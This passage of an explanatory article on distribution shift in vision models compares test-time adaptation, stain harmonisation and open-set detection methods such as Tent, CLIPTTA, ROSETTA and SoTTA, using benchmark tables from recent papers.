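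Networks without batch normalisation also have this problem. Schneider and colleagues trained two kinds of ResNet-50 without it, which had mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4. These were better than the ordinary ResNet-50's mCE before correction but much worse than its mCE after correction. The researchers suggest that networks without batch normalisation undergo the same internal shift, but that it is harder to fix because it isn't confined to a few stored numbers.

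### When harmonising removes the disease

Stain and scanner harmonisation applies a similar idea to pixels. The simplest version shifts and stretches the colours of a new slide until their mean and spread match those of a reference set. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adaptive normalisation helped remove differences between sets of tissue images.

Harmonising works if the stain caused the difference, but it can do serious damage if the difference comes from the patients. Suppose cancerous tiles measure 70 on some scale of purple, normal tiles measure 50, and a classifier labels anything above 60 as cancerous. In the reference set, 20% of tiles are cancerous, so the mean is 54. A new slide from the same laboratory is mostly tumour, with 80% cancerous tiles and a mean of 66. The spread is the same in both, so harmonising subtracts 12 from every tile. This moves the cancerous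 tiles to 58, and the classifier misses all of them.

Re-estimating batch statistics has the same weakness, because it also treats any change in the average as a fault. The kind of shift should decide the remedy here. Colours should be harmonised when the stain has changed, but not when the prevalence has. The method by Roschewitz and colleagues, which tries to tell prevalence shift from covariate shift in a batch of images, would be useful before any correction.

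### Adapting CLIP during use

Test-time adaptation needs an objective that works without labels. The usual choice is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. Tent, a method from 2021, adjusts the scales and shifts in a network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its answers. The hope is that a network that separates the foggy pictures more decisively will also separate them more correctly.

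Tent works poorly for CLIP even when every object belongs to a known class. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports that CLIP with Tent averages only 25.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and gives wrong answers with high confidence. Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPTTA*, argue that Tent's objective doesn't fit the way CLIP was trained. CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions in a batch, while Tent makes the model more confident in its answer for each picture separately. This reinforces the model's mistakes, and the model can end up giving nearly every picture the same few labels.

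CLIPTTA instead gives each picture the caption of its predicted class, and then asks how clearly the picture matches its own and the other captions in the batch. If $\hat t_j$ is the embedding of picture $j$'s caption, the probability that picture $i$ matches it is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot \hat t_j/\tau)}{\sum_{l} \exp(z_i \cdot \hat t_l/\tau)}.$$

The method lowers the entropy of these probabilities. If the model calls every picture in the batch a car, all the captions are the same and the probabilities are equal whatever the picture shows. Changing the encoder then can't lower the entropy, so the adaptation stops, whereas Tent would keep pushing the model towards "car". Lafon and colleagues found that their loss consistently did better than entropy-based losses across 75 datasets.

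*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares its method for CLIP with general methods such as Tent, methods that need no training, and other methods designed for CLIP, such as Mint. The paper's method changes only the scales and shifts in the image encoder's layer normalisation.

It also treats each type of corruption as a separate stream of images at severity 5, and Bao and colleagues likewise adapted Mint to each corruption independently. This is a common way to run these tests, but sorting the images by corruption gives the method part of a diagnosis, which a car driving out of fog into a sunset wouldn't have.

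### When the right answer isn't on the list

When an input belongs to a new class, the immediate remedy is for the model to abstain from labelling it. A hospital can then refer a scan to a radiologist, while a car has to slow down or hand control to its driver. Abstaining doesn't teach the model the new class, so the hospital will have to keep referring scans that show the same new disease.

The lasting remedy is to add a class. A linear probe on DINOv2's largest encoder then needs 1,536 more weights, one more offset and labelled examples to train them. Referral can supply those examples, since the radiologist names the disease on each flagged scan. CLIP needs only a sentence describing the new class, if it learned what the disease looks like during pretraining. With either model, some images from the old classes can be misclassified as the new one.

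A change to an existing definition is harder to handle. Lamaakal and colleagues point out that most methods for updating a model try to prevent forgetting, but after a revision the model should forget the old knowledge that is now wrong. Their method compares the old and new written definitions to find what changed, and uses a few newly labelled images to identify which images the change affects. It then tries to alter the model's answers only for those images. They report that this balances learning the new rule with keeping what is still valid better than changing CLIP's prompts or ordinary fine-tuning does.

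Sharpening, harmonising or retraining on blurred pictures cannot replace these steps. Adding a label, in turn, does not help with a blurred scan of a disease the model has already learned. These two mismatches between remedy and shift waste effort, but some others make the model worse.

### Surer of the wrong answer

In the earlier example of an auto-rickshaw and four labels, "car" got 53%, and the entropy was 1.17. Tent can lower the entropy by widening the gaps between the scores. Doubling the gaps raises "car" to 78% and lowers the entropy to 0.73, which makes the model more confident in a wrong answer. For a foggy car, the same step would have made it more confident in a correct one. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two pictures because it doesn't account for the possibility that none of the four labels is right.

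The damage can spread because the adjusted scales and shifts apply to every later picture. In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) give examples from driving scenes containing guardrails and a garbage truck, which the model's training labels don't cover. Long adaptation to such scenes made models significantly worse, so they propose discarding updates that look unreliable.

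*Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that existing methods became worse at both classifying known objects and detecting unknown ones when the images included unknown classes. The paper's explanation is that unknown objects distort the re-estimated statistics, and that lowering the entropy of the model's predictions for them makes it overconfident. Its own method, UniEnt, first sorts the images, then lowers entropy for those that look known and raises it for those that look unknown.

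*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that help to separate the two causes. All the images are corrupted at severity 5. The unknown objects are house numbers in the two CIFAR tests and photographs of classes outside ImageNet in the other two. Each cell gives accuracy on known classes, then the AUROC for detecting unknown ones, both in percent. ROSETTA is the paper's own method.

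| Test images | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent | Tent with ROSETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 81.7 / 77.9 | 84.2 / 80.4 | 79.4 / 65.4 | 84.3 / 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.3 / 60.6 | 57.2 / 72.5 | 54.7 / 65.0 | 59.4 / 91.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 22.3 / 53.8 | 37.0 / 61.1 | 29.0 / 49.8 | 37.3 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 28.2 / 49.6 | 43.6 / 55.9 | 45.8 / 51.3 | 48.0 / 57.4 |

Re-estimating the statistics improved accuracy and AUROC in every row, so this remedy worked here despite the unknown objects. Tent re-estimates the statistics and also minimises entropy, so the difference between the third and fourth columns is roughly the effect of minimising entropy. That step lowered AUROC in all four tests, by 5 to 15 points. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points in three of them and raised it by about 2 points on ImageNet-C.

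Compared with doing nothing, Tent reduced accuracy only on CIFAR-10-C, and it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by nearly 18 points. An engineer who measured only accuracy on known classes could reasonably conclude that Tent was a success, but would miss its effect on the detection of unknown classes.

Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the length of the embeddings. In the networks they studied, the easiest way to lower entropy is to lengthen every embedding, which enlarges all the logits. Unknown objects normally have shorter embeddings than known ones, and lengthening both makes them harder to tell apart. ROSETTA keeps the entropy term but adds two others. One turns the embeddings of objects that appear known towards their class's average direction, and the other shortens the embeddings of objects that appear unknown.

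That explanation can't apply directly to CLIP, which rescales every embedding to length one. Minimising entropy must instead turn each embedding towards one of the sentences. Tests on CLIP show that this can still harm detection.

### Do the fixes work outside their home benchmark?

Most remedies must first sort images into known and unknown objects, and they do this poorly. Zhao and colleagues tried every possible threshold on two common scores, entropy and energy. Even the best threshold for each test sorted only about 60% to 76% of images correctly. The methods therefore mistake many blurred cars for unknown objects, and some unknown objects for cars.

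The most impressive results come from easy cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents UAPA, a method that sorts images by combining two signs of familiarity: how close the embedding lies to a known class and how much evidence the model's scores contain. UAPA reached an AUROC of 96.2% in telling corrupted CIFAR-10 objects from corrupted house numbers.

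When Hu and colleagues held back some of CIFAR's own classes as the unknown ones, the best method reached an AUROC of 64.3% and Tent reached 61.2%, so a method designed for unknown classes made little difference. This test is more informative than one that uses house numbers as the unknown classes, because a new disease probably resembles the diseases on a hospital's list more than house numbers resemble CIFAR's classes.

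The fixes also depend on the kind of network. Zhao and colleagues used ResNets and similar designs, but most foundation models are transformers. Hu and colleagues tested a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

| Method | Accuracy on known classes (%) | AUROC for unknown classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.1 | 48.5 |
| Tent | 26.5 | 52.7 |
| UniEnt | 24.2 | 46.9 |
| ROSETTA | 23.9 | 48.8 |
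| UAPA | 28.5 | 52.9 |

UniEnt and ROSETTA, which are designed to prevent harm from unknown classes, both did worse than plain Tent. UAPA improved accuracy by 2 points over Tent but barely improved detection, and every AUROC is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The transformer in this test was a weak classifier to begin with, so a stronger encoder might give a different result.

ROSETTA and UniEnt had very little effect in real weather. Zhao and colleagues adapted a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes to street scenes in fog, rain and snow, and at night. ROSETTA changed Tent's overlap score by 0.01 to 0.25 points, and UniEnt lowered it slightly or left it unchanged.

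### Treatment with and without a diagnosis

The most direct comparison of adaptation with and without knowledge of the kind of shift used CLIP. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of unknown classes from four other datasets. They ran each adaptation method in three ways: learning only from pictures of known classes, which requires identifying those pictures perfectly; learning from pictures selected by a detector; and learning from every picture.

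The table gives the harmonic mean, in percent, of accuracy on known classes and the share of unknown pictures detected. CLIP without adaptation scored 86.5. SoTTA learns only from the pictures the model is most confident about, and TPT adjusts the text prompt instead of the image encoder.

| Method | Perfect diagnosis | Detector's diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 89.3 | 77.8 | 69.4 |
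| SoTTA | 89.7 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| TPT | 88.2 | 85.7 | 80.9 |

Each method did better when the diagnosis was more accurate. With a perfect diagnosis, adaptation improved on unadapted CLIP, but only by 2 to 3 points. With a realistic detector, Tent scored almost 9 points lower than unadapted CLIP, and only SoTTA scored higher, by 0.4 points. Across 44 pairs of datasets, Cao and colleagues found that unadapted CLIP usually did better than the adapted versions.

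Tent's loss came entirely from detecting fewer unknown pictures. When it used the detector's diagnosis, its accuracy on known classes rose from 82.6% to 88.7%, but the share of unknown pictures detected fell from 91.1% to 70.2%. This fall is partly because unknown pictures produce much larger updates than known ones, often ten times larger, so a few that the detector misses can outweigh many known pictures.

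SoTTA's results suggest that a careful method can work without much of the diagnosis. With no diagnosis, SoTTA scored only 4 points lower than with a perfect one, while Tent scored 20 points lower. Switching from Tent to SoTTA helped more than giving Tent a detector.

Cao and colleagues' solution is to leave CLIP unchanged and train a separate detector for unknown objects during use, with CLIP's judgments as labels. They add some images of random noise to the training, because the detector would otherwise start to flag known objects after a period without unknown ones. On ImageNet, this improved the combined score by 8.3 points over existing adaptation methods. Leaving CLIP unchanged protects it from bad updates, but also rules out repairing it.

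This experiment does not test whether identifying a corruption, such as blur, helps to choose a remedy. The known pictures were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs without added corruption, and the diagnosis concerned only whether a class was known.

### What broad pretraining does without a diagnosis

One could argue that the effort spent on diagnosis would be better spent on a stronger encoder, and Schneider and colleagues have some evidence for this. A large ResNeXt network trained on ImageNet had an mCE of 66.6, which fell to 56.7 with re-estimated statistics. The same network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures had an mCE of 51.7 without any correction. Re-estimating its statistics barely changed that figure, and made a larger version slightly worse, raising its mCE from 45.7 to 47.3.

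Broad pretraining therefore helped more than the targeted remedy, and made that remedy useless or mildly harmful. DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 suggests that the trend has continued. The case for relying on broad pretraining is strong for ordinary blur and weather. It is weaker for differences in staining between laboratories, since pathology encoders often learn to recognise the laboratory too, and it doesn't apply to classes that the classification head has no output for.

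Another objection is that the kind of shift is a poor way to sort remedies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, groups methods by the shift they mainly address, but notes that many newer adaptation methods designed for covariate shift also handle new classes. Identifying the shift correctly is also of little use if the methods designed for it don't work, as with the label-shift methods that Gardner and colleagues tested on tabular data.

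Referring a scan doesn't strictly require identifying the kind of shift either. In the example of the thousand scans, a detector that flagged 80 scans of the new disease and exactly the 60 blurred scans that the classifier misreads would handle 95% correctly, without having to identify which scans were blurred. That is better than any result in the table, so a hospital should usually prefer a detector of likely errors to a detector of new classes.

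The cause of the errors still matters after the referral, because blur means the scanner needs servicing, while a new disease means the model needs a new label. An error detector gives the same alarm for both, so a person has to look at the flagged scans to find the cause. Looking at twenty might be enough, and would probably be more reliable than any of the automatic methods.

Both kinds of shift can also occur together, as when a scan is blurred and shows a disease the classifier has no label for. Sharpening the scan makes the picture clearer, but the classifier still can't identify the disease. The hospital then needs to correct the blur and detect the unknown disease, without the correction disabling the detection, as happened with Tent. One way is to let the classifier adapt while an unchanged copy of the model detects unknown objects. UAPA does part of this. It uses a copy whose weights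 it never updates to measure how close each picture is to the known classes.
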